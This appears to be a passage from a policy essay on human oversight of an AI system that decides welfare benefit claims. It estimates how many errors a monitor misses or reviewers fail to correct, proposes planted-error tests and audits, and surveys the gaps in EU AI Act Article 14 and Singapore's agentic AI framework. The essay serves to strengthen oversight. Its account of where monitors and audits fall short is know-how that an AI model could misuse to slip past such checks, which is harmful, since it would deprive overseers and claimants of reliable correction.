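| Deciding 500 claims twice, to test the rules | 1,000 |
| Preparing planted errors | 1,000 |
| Drills and checks on old records | 800 |

The tests take about 13% of the reviewers' time. This leaves them just over two and a half hours for each flagged case instead of three.

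If that is still enough time, and the monitor and reviewers perform as they did in the earlier example, 5,290 wrong decisions remain. The monitor misses 500 of these, reviewers create 990 by overriding correct decisions, and the other 3,800 are errors that the monitor flags but reviewers fail to correct. Even if a second monitor flagged all 500 missed errors, reviewers would correct only 300 of them. Raising the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct from 60% to 80% would fix another 1,900. The agency should therefore spend its money on software that takes reviewers to the right payslip, and buy a second monitor only if audits show that the first misses a large category of errors.

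Nobody would read the 970,700 decisions that the monitor doesn't flag, except for the samples. The audits could miss a small group of claimants whom the system treats badly, or a mistake that the caseworkers also make. They would measure decisions against the agency's own rules, so they couldn't show that a rule was unjust. Managers could also ignore the package's reports, as Australian officials ignored the warnings about Robodebt.

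Staff who couldn't judge the AI's decisions could still run drills, retrieve records and disconnect a monitor. But they couldn't investigate a random sample of decisions, so they wouldn't know how many real errors were getting through. A hospital could fill some of this gap by using planted errors and old scans whose diagnoses are known. An organisation that relied on AI for one-off strategic advice might have nothing comparable.

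### What the rules demand

In the EU, the main rule on overseeing high-risk AI systems is Article 14 of the AI Act. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The company that provides it must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
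- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

These abilities match several of the requirements, especially the power to stop, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers use them successfully. An overseer could describe automation bias accurately and still approve wrong decisions. Sterz and colleagues, who examined a near-final version in 2024, found the list poorly structured and noted that it covers understanding the system's output but doesn't mention its input. They also expected courts to have to work out what "effectively" means.

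Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. Article 14 does not require anyone to test whether the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

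The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law delayed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, days before they were due to start, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* by the law firm Cooley. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. A benefits agency could have even longer, because a timeline from the think tank FPF (2026) has a separate entry for systems intended for public authorities.

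Singapore's framework for AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as making payments, comes closer to recommending a test. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it in January. The framework advises organisations to limit what agents can do and to decide where they need a person's approval. IMDA, the agency that wrote it, gives high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples, and recommends regular audits of whether human oversight is still effective. An organisation could carry out such audits by planting errors. But the framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

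Neither Article 14 nor Singapore's framework requires anyone to measure how many planted errors staff correct, whether a monitor misses the errors its system tends to make, or what happens when a monitor breaks down. They also don't require anyone to measure how long it takes to undo a bad batch of decisions, how many wronged people get a correction, or whether staff are losing their skills. The GDPR gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, but that right doesn't show how many people with a good case succeed. Other parts of the AI Act cover remedies and the monitoring of systems after release, and technical standards may eventually add detail to Article 14.

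Measurement of this kind is normal in other fields. Airline pilots, for example, must pass regular simulator checks to keep flying. An opinion piece in the Norwegian outlet Digi.no argues that Norway should require organisations to document that people have control, not just that people are involved.

An agency that is about to automate has a reason to start measuring how well its caseworkers decide claims before the law requires it. Once they have spent a year approving a system's decisions, the agency can no longer find out how well they decided claims before the system was introduced.
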